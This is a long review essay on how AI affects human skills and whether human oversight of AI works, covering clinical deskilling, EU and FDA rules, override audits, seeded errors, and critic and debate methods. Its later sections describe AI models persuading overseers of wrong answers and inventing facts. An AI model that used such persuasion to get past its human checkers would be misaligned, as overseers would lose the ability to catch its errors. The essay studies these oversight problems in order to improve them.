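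There is good evidence for hints, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the guarded tutor also had the correct solutions, which the plain chatbot lacked. The result on matched problems comes from a later experiment by Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung, described in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*. All the students had an AI tutor, but for some of them an algorithm adjusted the difficulty of the problems to their performance.

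Making help slightly harder to get might also protect learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people used AI more when it was easier to get, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. But people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask.

The most common recommendation for doctors is to work regularly without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule routine work or simulation with the AI off, and Levartovsky and Kopylov want the same for trainees. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration has already given pilots similar advice, to use autopilot less. But the Polish doctors worked without AI on nearly half their patients, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI did cause that fall, unaided work alone is not enough to prevent it, and doctors may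 also need feedback on their performance.

Unaided sessions could also lead doctors to miss adenomas that AI would have helped them find. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points, as in the pooled trials, a clinic that did 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without it would miss adenomas in about 8 more patients. If AI makes no difference in everyday practice, as some studies have found, the sessions would cause no additional misses. Simulation with recorded cases avoids this risk, and doctors can learn immediately what they missed.

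In the experiments that Berger and colleagues reviewed, outcome feedback was associated with better results among people working with AI. Those results don't show whether feedback preserves people's skill when they work without AI. The editorial on the Japanese study recommends structured feedback for doctors with low detection rates, who did not improve with AI alone.

A radiology department could require residents to record their findings before they see the AI's marks, but such rules are hard to enforce. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25% to 35% of participants used AI after being told not to, and the researchers eventually relied on screen recordings to check. Fischer and colleagues' result is also a reason not to assume that a delay will help people learn, though reading a textbook is a very different task from searching an image.

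Exams without AI can reveal who has learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Users whose practice records showed a pattern that the paper links to AI use gained skill more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite competitions. The paper's explanation for this exception is that AI-free qualification admits people who use AI to support their practice and excludes those who use it as a substitute. If so, the exams select skilled people without necessarily making anyone more skilled.

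Hospitals seldom have such a test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use are much better evidence of people applying existing skills than of people gaining new ones. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, a clinic would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before AI and another 820 after. The average doctor in the Polish study did only 34 unaided colonoscopies after the AI arrived, so testing individual doctors on a standard set of recorded cases would be more practical.

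### Can some skills safely lapse?

People have given up many skills to machines without much regret. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* recalls 1960s fears that calculators would ruin children's grasp of mathematics, which proved unfounded because schools adapted. A post in the samirgrovermd newsletter argues that insisting on manual work is inefficient when a safe, regulated, automated alternative exists. On this view, medical educators should decide which skills to let go, which to keep at a safe minimum, and which new ones doctors need to oversee AI.

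Whether losing a skill to AI matters depends on what happens when the machine fails. A calculator rarely makes mistakes, and someone with a rough sense of numbers will notice an absurd result. But if an AI misses a flat growth in the bowel, nothing on the screen looks wrong, and only a doctor who can still spot such growths will catch it. A complete breakdown may be less dangerous, because staff will notice it and can postpone routine examinations.

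Shen and Tamkin made a similar distinction when they designed their quiz. They left out questions on writing code, partly because they expect remembering the exact form of commands to matter less as AI improves. They kept questions on reading code and finding errors because people need those skills to check AI-written code. A programmer can look up a forgotten command in seconds, but one who never learned to find errors may not notice that the code has any.

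A skill can also matter because other skills depend on it. Experienced radiologists could probably stop reading obviously normal mammograms without much harm, since they have already seen tens of thousands. Trainees may need those images to learn how much healthy breasts vary, and without that knowledge they would do worse on the difficult cases the AI leaves to them. A department might therefore let senior staff skip the low-risk images and have trainees read some of them.

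## Does giving a person the final say amount to real oversight?

Many laws and policies let an AI influence important decisions as long as a person can overrule it. This protects people only if the overseer notices when the AI is wrong, and automation bias or a loss of skill can prevent that.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has special rules for *high-risk* systems, including many of those used in hiring, policing, courts and medical devices. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

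- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

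Article 14 does not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 and the EU adopted one in July 2026. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, sets these dates:

| System | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, policing and courts | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
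| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private clinic could therefore use an old model for years without Article 14 applying to it.

The clause on automation bias is a weak requirement, because people can be aware of a bias and still have it. In the first ChatGPT trial, flawed advice misled even doctors who had taken a course on AI. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act's division of responsibility between developers and the organisations that use their systems does not match the causes of the bias. For example, a developer can display a score in a less misleading way, but only the hospital can give a radiologist more time to check it.

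### What the FDA asks of medical software

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a piece of software depends partly on whether a clinician can check it. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's latest guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets them.

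The fourth criterion requires that clinicians be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they rely mainly on their own judgment. FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which inputs the software needs, how it produces recommendations, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also alert clinicians when a patient's data are missing or unusual.

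Software for urgent decisions fails this test because clinicians are unlikely to have time for a review. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease, but it does intend to enforce them if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the agency still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

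The test does not affect most of the aids studied in radiology and endoscopy, because software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion and so remains a device however easy it is to check. The fourth criterion matters for aids that work from written records and test results, such as warnings about drug interactions or lists of possible diagnoses.

If one of those aids meets all four criteria, FDA does not review it as a device, so the clinician's own check becomes a more important safeguard. But the test in the guidance is only whether the software makes a proper review possible. The guidance says developers may sometimes need to do usability testing, but they don't have to show that clinicians catch wrong recommendations.

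### Can people do what the rules assume?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches assume an ability that people have not shown:

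- *No solely automated decisions:* an agency can get around this rule by having someone approve whatever the algorithm recommends.
- *Human discretion:* people often override algorithms when they shouldn't. Judges in several parts of the US frequently detained defendants whom a risk tool had recommended for release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.
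- *Meaningful involvement:* policies usually take this to mean that people can overrule the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the evidence. But explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

Green's second objection is that oversight rules make faulty algorithms seem safe and shift the blame to frontline staff. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, the people who chose to use such a system were more responsible than the officers.

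Courts can also mistake a judge's final say for real oversight. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, and upheld a sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, which gives it the influence that worried the court.

Green argues partly that checking a prediction is harder than making one. That seems right for a forecast of whether a defendant will commit another crime, but some advice, such as a warning about a drug interaction, is much easier to check. In the studies of colitis, spinal X-rays and growths in the colon, people also made more good overrides than bad ones.

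Experiments may also underestimate what trained overseers can do, because participants rarely get feedback. Berger and colleagues cite a survey of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI, only 6 of which told participants the right answers. But many real overseers get no feedback either, so the results may still describe them fairly well.

Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, but says how much is an open question. He proposes that agencies be required to justify in writing their use of an algorithm, with evidence that any human check works, and to get public approval before using it. This proposal makes sense even to someone more optimistic about overseers than Green, because an agency whose staff do catch errors could show that.

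### Screeners who saw the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether people catch errors in real work. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool labels some of the riskiest cases as mandatory investigations, and workers need a supervisor's approval to close these without investigating.

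For a time, the software read some of the data in the county's records as zero, so some scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases labeled mandatory, and 57% of those labeled that way by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions seem to have been sound, because the county accepted for services more than half of the cases that had scored too low, compared with 15% of the others.

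This is evidence that people can catch errors, but more than half of the mistaken mandatory labels still led to an investigation. Workers also showed little sign of noticing scores that were too high, except among the highest scores.

The conditions were also favourable for catching errors. Workers had the details of the call and could look up the records that the software had misread. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that later recruits might not do as well. In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the model should have produced. If the model works as designed but misjudges a family, the worker may find nothing in the records that contradicts the score.

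Workers also seem to have corrected individual cases without discovering the underlying fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have found it if the tool had displayed the information it used for each score. But they might instead have trusted that display and stopped looking at the original records. An organisation therefore needs someone to look for patterns in overrides, since several similar ones may indicate a fault that no individual worker can see.

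### Judges with and without a risk score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes an experiment that Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran with a Wisconsin judge who made initial decisions about releasing people after arrest. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw risk scores from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation based on them.

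Such decisions are hard to evaluate, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how random assignment gets around part of this problem. Here is a simplified example with made-up numbers:

| | Judge alone | Judge with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new offence | 560 | 570 |
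| Released, new offence | 140 | 150 |
| Detained | 300 | 280 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Because the assignment is random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would not offend if released. The judge with scores released 10 more of them, so the scores prevented 10 unnecessary detentions, even though nobody knows the total. The scores also led to 10 more releases that ended in an offence, so the total number of mistakes did not change. This reasoning requires that the scores affect defendants only through the judge's decision.

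In the real trial, the scores and recommendations did not clearly make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. The judge was therefore not just a rubber stamp, though other judges may respond to the tool differently. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

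Counting mistakes equally may also give the wrong answer. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a randomised trial in Utah to compare the human alone, the human with AI and the AI alone by expected utility, so different outcomes can have different values. In the example above, the scores do more harm than good if a release that ends in an offence is twice as bad as an unnecessary detention, but more good than harm if the unnecessary detention is twice as bad.

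### Who gets the blame for an override?

A radiologist who overrules an AI may also have to defend the decision in court. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked US adults to judge an imaginary lawsuit over a missed brain bleed or cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often when an AI had found the problem the radiologist missed than when there was no AI. They tended to be less harsh on the radiologist when told how often the AI raised false alarms.

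The participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate as a jury would, so real verdicts may differ. But if radiologists expect jurors to react this way, they have a reason to accept findings they believe are wrong. Dismissing a real cancer could lead to a lawsuit, while following a false alarm usually means extra tests for the patient and little legal risk for the radiologist.

If fear of liability discouraged radiologists from rejecting AI warnings, it would undermine oversight in screening, where they have to reject many. In the MASAI trial, they rejected even most of the AI's strongest warnings. A hospital that records how often its AI's warnings are wrong would have evidence that rejecting one can be reasonable. Reader studies can easily miss the effect of liability, because no patient can sue over an answer in an experiment.

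### What a 5% override rate can hide

According to Green, some European and British guidance warns that decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But a low override rate alone is little evidence of weak oversight. Suppose two hospitals use the same AI for yes-or-no decisions, and doctors at both override it in 5% of cases. The overrides could mostly correct the AI's mistakes at one hospital and mostly replace correct answers with wrong ones at the other.

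| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI right | 950 | 950 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Good overrides (AI was wrong) | 40 | 5 |
| Bad overrides (AI was right) | 10 | 45 |
| Final decisions right | 980 | 910 |

The last row is the AI's correct answers plus the good overrides minus the bad ones. Doctors at Hospital A catch 40 of the AI's 50 mistakes, so human correction works there. Doctors at Hospital B catch only 5 and introduce 45 new ones, so their patients would get more accurate decisions if nobody checked the AI. A regulator who looked only at the override rate would think the two hospitals were equally good at oversight.

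Even Hospital A's figures do not show that the AI is useful. If its doctors would have been right in 985 cases without the AI, the AI is making them worse despite their good overrides. A hospital therefore has to measure the doctors alone, the AI alone and the two together on comparable cases. Repeating the doctors-only test over time would also reveal any loss of skill.

In screening, hospitals may need years to find out which overrides were good, but they can get an answer sooner by using cases with known outcomes.

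### Planting errors on purpose

A *seeded error* is a known mistake that testers place in the AI's output to see whether people catch it. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. A hospital could run such a test as follows:

1. Choose past cases with confirmed diagnoses.
2. Change the AI's output in some of them to imitate mistakes the model really makes, and leave it correct in the others.
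3. Mix these cases into the normal workload, with safeguards so that no patient's care depends on them.
4. Count how many errors staff catch and how many correct outputs they reject.

The count needs both figures, because someone who rejected everything the AI produced would catch every error.

Seeded errors can also help estimate how many real ones get through. If the two kinds are equally hard to catch, then

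real errors ≈ real errors caught × (seeded errors planted / seeded errors caught)

Suppose staff catch 12 of 20 seeded errors and, over the same period, 30 real ones. The AI probably made about 30 × 20/12 = 50 real errors, and 20 of them got past the staff. But 20 seeded errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share of errors that staff catch runs from 36% to 81%, so the AI could have made anywhere from about 37 to 83 real errors.

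The estimate will be too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. A doctor who rejects an absurd diagnosis might still miss a plausible but wrong one. Planting many errors may make staff unusually alert, but with only a few, it takes a long time to get a useful result. Telling staff the correct answer after each test case would also give them some of the feedback that their normal work lacks.

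### How well could anyone have done?

A poor result can mean that the overseer used the available information badly or that the information was not good enough. Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these possibilities by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge 1,000 scans. They agree on 900, of which 890 are right. They disagree on the other 100, and who is right depends on the quality of the image:

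| Disagreements | Scans | AI right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Blurred images | 40 | 10 | 30 |

The AI alone is right in 950 cases. An ideal decision-maker who knew these figures would follow the AI on clear images and the doctor on blurred ones, and be right in 970. Oversight that uses only this information can therefore add at most 20 correct decisions.

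Suppose the real doctor overrides the AI on 12 clear images and 28 blurred ones, and that 23 of these 40 overrides are good and 17 are bad. The final decisions are right in 956 cases, so the doctor has achieved 6 of the possible 20 extra correct decisions. The ideal decision-maker also overrides the AI 40 times, so the doctor's problem is choosing the wrong cases. Telling this doctor to trust the AI either more or less would not address this. A doctor who never overrode the AI would miss all 20 extra correct decisions by relying on it too much.

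The ideal score also shows when the task itself gives a person no way to improve on the AI. If nobody recorded image quality, the best rule for the 100 disagreements would be to follow the AI every time, because it is right in 60 of them. The ideal decision-maker would then do no better than the AI alone. Hullman and colleagues see this problem in some experiments on AI advice.

This benchmark includes only the information that researchers recorded. A doctor who has examined the patient may know something decisive that is not in the data, and so could do better than the benchmark. But if the benchmark is no higher than the AI's own score and the doctor has no extra knowledge, no amount of effort or training will make the doctor's check improve on that score. The hospital would have to give the doctor new information, such as earlier scans or the results of another test.

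## What can people still add when the model is better than they are?

In several recent trials, a language model working alone diagnosed written cases better than doctors who had its help. The model helped most of these doctors, but copying its answers would have helped them more.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work on complex cases using their usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. Sánchez reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a later trial of decisions about patients' care, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors took part, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. However, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), they took longer and still did not outperform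 GPT-4 alone.

Goh and colleagues proposed that doctors might have written poor prompts, held on to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted those ideas. They did not test these explanations, but a trial with a newer model suggests that poor prompts are not the main problem.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, up to ten difficult cases. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors in the AI group answered first and then saw fixed suggestions from GPT-5, so they didn't have to write prompts. On 178 occasions the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left the other 93 wrong.

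Wrong advice seems to have done little damage. Only 1 of the 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a bad suggestion, although GPT-5 may also have been right in many of those 69 cases.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an aid that searches medical texts and cites its sources. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 questions about skin disease, first alone and then with the aid. The published counts imply that the aid alone would have been right 87.5% of the time. The doctors rightly rejected its advice 31 times but wrongly rejected it 61 times, so their final answers were less accurate than the aid's advice.

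| Trial | Model | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85%* | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

*The higher score is for doctors who saw the AI's analysis before answering.

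The trials used different cases and scoring, so the rows are not comparable. Doctors came closest to the model's own score in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where the remaining difference could be chance. But the model's own score there comes from only 30 answers.

Training may help doctors use a good model. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which doctors who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a language model, compared with 42.6% without one. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports that wrong advice still lowered the accuracy of the trained doctors in Qazi's planted-error trial by 14 to 18 percentage points.

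### Forecasters and bots

People have also lost most of their lead in forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how far the bot team trailed:

| Period | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
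|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer lead was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). Professionals still took the top four places in a ranking of individual people and bots, but they held six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. Choosing the right bots also mattered, because a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on another benchmark in July 2026.

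Averaging the two teams' forecasts might not improve accuracy much, because Byun and Wilder found that people and GPT-5 made very similar errors when predicting future events. A forecaster who knows something the bots don't might add more than one who reads the same news they do.

### Why a reliable model is hard to check

Even if a checker's skill stays the same, checking becomes less useful as a model improves. Let *e* be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, *s* the share of those errors that the checker corrects, and *f* the share of right answers that the checker spoils. Then

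change in accuracy = *e* × *s* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a checker corrects 60% of errors and spoils 3% of right answers. In 10,000 cases, the result would be:

| Model's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,200 | 240 | +960 |
| 95% | 300 | 285 | +15 |
| 99% | 60 | 297 | −237 |

The same checker who greatly improves the weakest model's answers makes the best model's answers worse. To avoid lowering the best model's accuracy, this person could change no more than about one in 165 of its right answers to wrong ones.

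Checkers will probably also get worse at finding errors as the model makes fewer of them. Someone who finds one error in 100 answers has less reason to look hard at each answer than someone who finds 20, and has fewer errors to learn from. This would be the dominance trap that Campagner and colleagues warn about.

The kidney trial offers weak evidence that people try less hard when they expect help. Before they saw GPT-5's suggestions, doctors in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. They may have put less effort into an answer they knew they could revise, but they also had less experience, with a median of 10 years compared with 15.

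### Did better AI make recruiters careless?

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested the effect of reliability directly by having 181 professional recruiters judge 44 job applications by the applicants' mathematical ability, which an international test of adult skills had measured. Some had an AI that was right 85% of the time, some had one that was right 75% of the time, and some had none.

In *Co-Intelligence*, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, Ethan Mollick reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, followed its recommendations blindly, and made worse decisions than recruiters with the weaker AI or none. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel".

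Collins read the working paper and disputes that conclusion. By his calculation, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. Both AIs therefore helped slightly, and the difference between them was only one percentage point.

The weaker AI came out ahead on the measure Dell'Acqua chose in advance, which used recruiters' confidence in their decisions. But the result was barely statistically significant, and only with some extra controls. The recruiters had also read different descriptions of the two AIs. One was described as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, the other as performing "well" and making "some". Collins doubts that a new experiment would reproduce the difference in decisions, but is more confident in the findings on time and effort.

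Collins draws the opposite conclusion from Mollick's, that employers should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one. The better AI was right 85% of the time, but recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time.

Recruiters were 11 points less accurate than the better AI, so they must have overruled it on at least one application in ten rather than following it blindly. They could still have been careless, since someone who only glances at an application may overrule the AI for a bad reason. Making them pay more attention would help only if it improved their choice of when to overrule. The experiment also tested only one part of a recruiter's work, predicting a test score from a written application, and gives little evidence about what recruiters might learn in an interview.

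### What might people know or do that the model can't?

The most promising thing people can add is *information the model lacks*. Most of the diagnostic trials can't test this, because the researchers gave the model the same written case as the doctors. Someone had already examined the patient, asked the questions and left most irrelevant details out of the case. In the chest X-ray experiment, seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, made radiologists more accurate.

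*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI in conditions closer to ordinary practice. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI listened and suggested diagnoses and further questions, using only the conversation and not the case file. Doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. The tool's maker took part in the research.

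The study also shows why it matters whether the doctor and the model have different information. In consultations without AI support, the software still produced suggestions but hid them. When a hidden suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time. When they could see the wrong suggestion, they gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time, though the difference could be due to chance. Much of what looks like copying may therefore be the doctor and the model drawing the same wrong conclusion from the same conversation.

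*Unusual cases* are a weaker reason to expect people to add something. Amoei and colleagues point out that doctors and language models fail for different reasons. Doctors get tired and give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently, while models invent facts and can change their answers when the same information comes in a different order. But both may fail on a hard case. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program each ran a million tests and failed together much more often than expected by chance. They also cite evidence that cancers that are hard for radiologists to find on a mammogram are hard for AI too.

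The kidney cases were difficult, yet GPT-5 outscored unaided doctors by 40 points. Difficulty alone is therefore not enough reason to give a case to a person. The broken-leg argument applies only when the person can recognise a decisive fact that the model has missed.

Amoei and colleagues propose that, before adopting a model, a hospital count how many of its own cases the clinician and the model both get wrong. In their example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases. They suggest rejecting a model if the shared errors exceed that number by more than 20%, so this one would fail.

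That threshold seems too strict. The clinician is right in 60 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong, so a good check could still catch many of the model's errors. The test also needs a very large sample. At these error rates, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000.

*Values and trade-offs* give people a role that does not depend on accuracy. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. Even with a more accurate model, someone has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed cancer. But a hospital can make that decision once, when it sets the threshold for calling women back. A patient's wish to avoid surgery, however, varies from person to person, and the model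 won't have that information unless somebody asks.

People do not necessarily apply an agreed standard better than a model does. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the model was right and people were wrong on a large share of the questions about bias and fairness. Those questions had an answer key, so the results cannot show who should choose the standard.

Responsibility is a reason to keep a person in charge even if that person catches few errors. A patient can question a doctor about a decision and complain about it. But a legal duty to oversee an AI does not make anyone able to spot its mistakes, and in the chest X-ray experiment even a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Responsible people may be more useful controlling the system than reviewing each answer. Amoei and colleagues want named staff to have the power to pause a tool and a duty to order a new audit after every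 major update.

### Critics, debates and evidence

Companies that develop language models have the same problem as hospitals. People rate the models' answers during training, and if they reward answers that only look good, the models will produce more of them. Researchers have therefore tried to use AI to help people judge AI.

One method is a *critic*, a model that points out flaws in another model's work. In 2024 OpenAI tested a critic called CriticGPT on code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

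Another method is *debate*, in which models argue for opposite answers and a person judges which is right. Debate is meant to make false arguments easier to spot by having an opponent attack them. Jain and colleagues cite earlier studies in which debate helped only when the debaters had information the judge lacked.

Jain and colleagues compared debate with several other kinds of help. Participants judged whether sentences from Google's Gemini model were accurate, using a set of 1,918 with known answers. An AI that searched the web judged each of the same sentences 50 times. Its majority answer was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. Its confidence in each answer was the share of the 50 judgments that agreed with the majority.

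On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people those sentences and the AI the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The AI was better than people overall, but synergy was still possible because its confidence showed where it was weak. This result is more hopeful than the fact-checking forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, in which people added almost nothing.

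The researchers then tried to help people with those 280 difficult sentences. The most useful display showed only the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected from them, without its verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% against 61.5%).

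People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right, reaching about 86%, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Debate made no significant difference in either case, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored it. The debate had only one round, so a longer exchange might work better.

With the evidence display and majority voting, the combined accuracy of people and AI rose to 91.3%. Practice probably accounts for some of that gain, because the people in this round could have taken part in earlier ones. In a later round, the same pool of people had become much better at the task, and combined accuracy reached 90.3% when they had no help from the AI. The evidence display no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than they were alone.

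### Splitting a judgment into parts

A person who can't judge a long answer might still be able to judge each claim in it. Shi and colleagues tested this idea by having Gemini divide each question into smaller ones. Gemini answered those it was confident about, left the rest to the person, and then combined all the answers into a final one for the person to review.

On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini answered 96% of the parts and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. People therefore mostly reviewed finished answers, which is the task the method was supposed to replace.

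In the researchers' other method, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with a reason for each. They put the answers in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence so that people would not simply pick its top answer. When that answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a test about lying models and 16% of the time in a test about values, which is worse than choosing at random. Either the reasons steered people towards Sonnet's top answer, or Sonnet tends to rank first the wrong answers that people also find convincing.

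Both methods also seem to have made people more willing to call any plan safe. In a test of AI agents, people without help correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 84.9% for people who worked through the parts and 81.2% for those who saw the list of answers. But accuracy on safe plans rose with help. An overall accuracy score could therefore hide the drop on unsafe plans, even though approving a dangerous plan may do far more harm than rejecting a harmless one.

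Dividing the questions by confidence worked for Jain and colleagues but produced no average gain for Shi and colleagues, whose models' confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right answer 73% of the time, and Gemini's 68%. Sending people the cases that a model is likely to get wrong works only if the model's confidence identifies those cases.

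### When a wrong answer is persuasive

A model that argues well can persuade people even when it is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that people who get an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which would defeat the purpose of having them check.

Models are already very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the policy positions they would argue for and spent an average of eight hours on paid preparation. In text conversations, they moved people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. AI moved attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% CI 3.1 to 6.1).

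Policy positions seldom have a right answer, so this contest does not show that AI can talk people out of a correct one. The skin disease trial provides more direct evidence. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors to judge whether the sources the aid cited supported its answer. They then looked at cases in which the doctor had been right at first and the aid was wrong. Doctors kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source supported the aid.

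Citations helped doctors accept good advice. Doctors who were wrong at first switched to the aid's right answer 77% of the time if they saw support for it in a source, and 34% of the time if they did not. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer from the aid, doctors who had been right gave up their own answer almost as often, 65% of the time.

The number of cases is small, and the trial did not randomly vary the citations. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible, which would make doctors more likely both to accept them and to see support for them in the sources. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing the same wrong answer to some doctors with a citation and to others without one.
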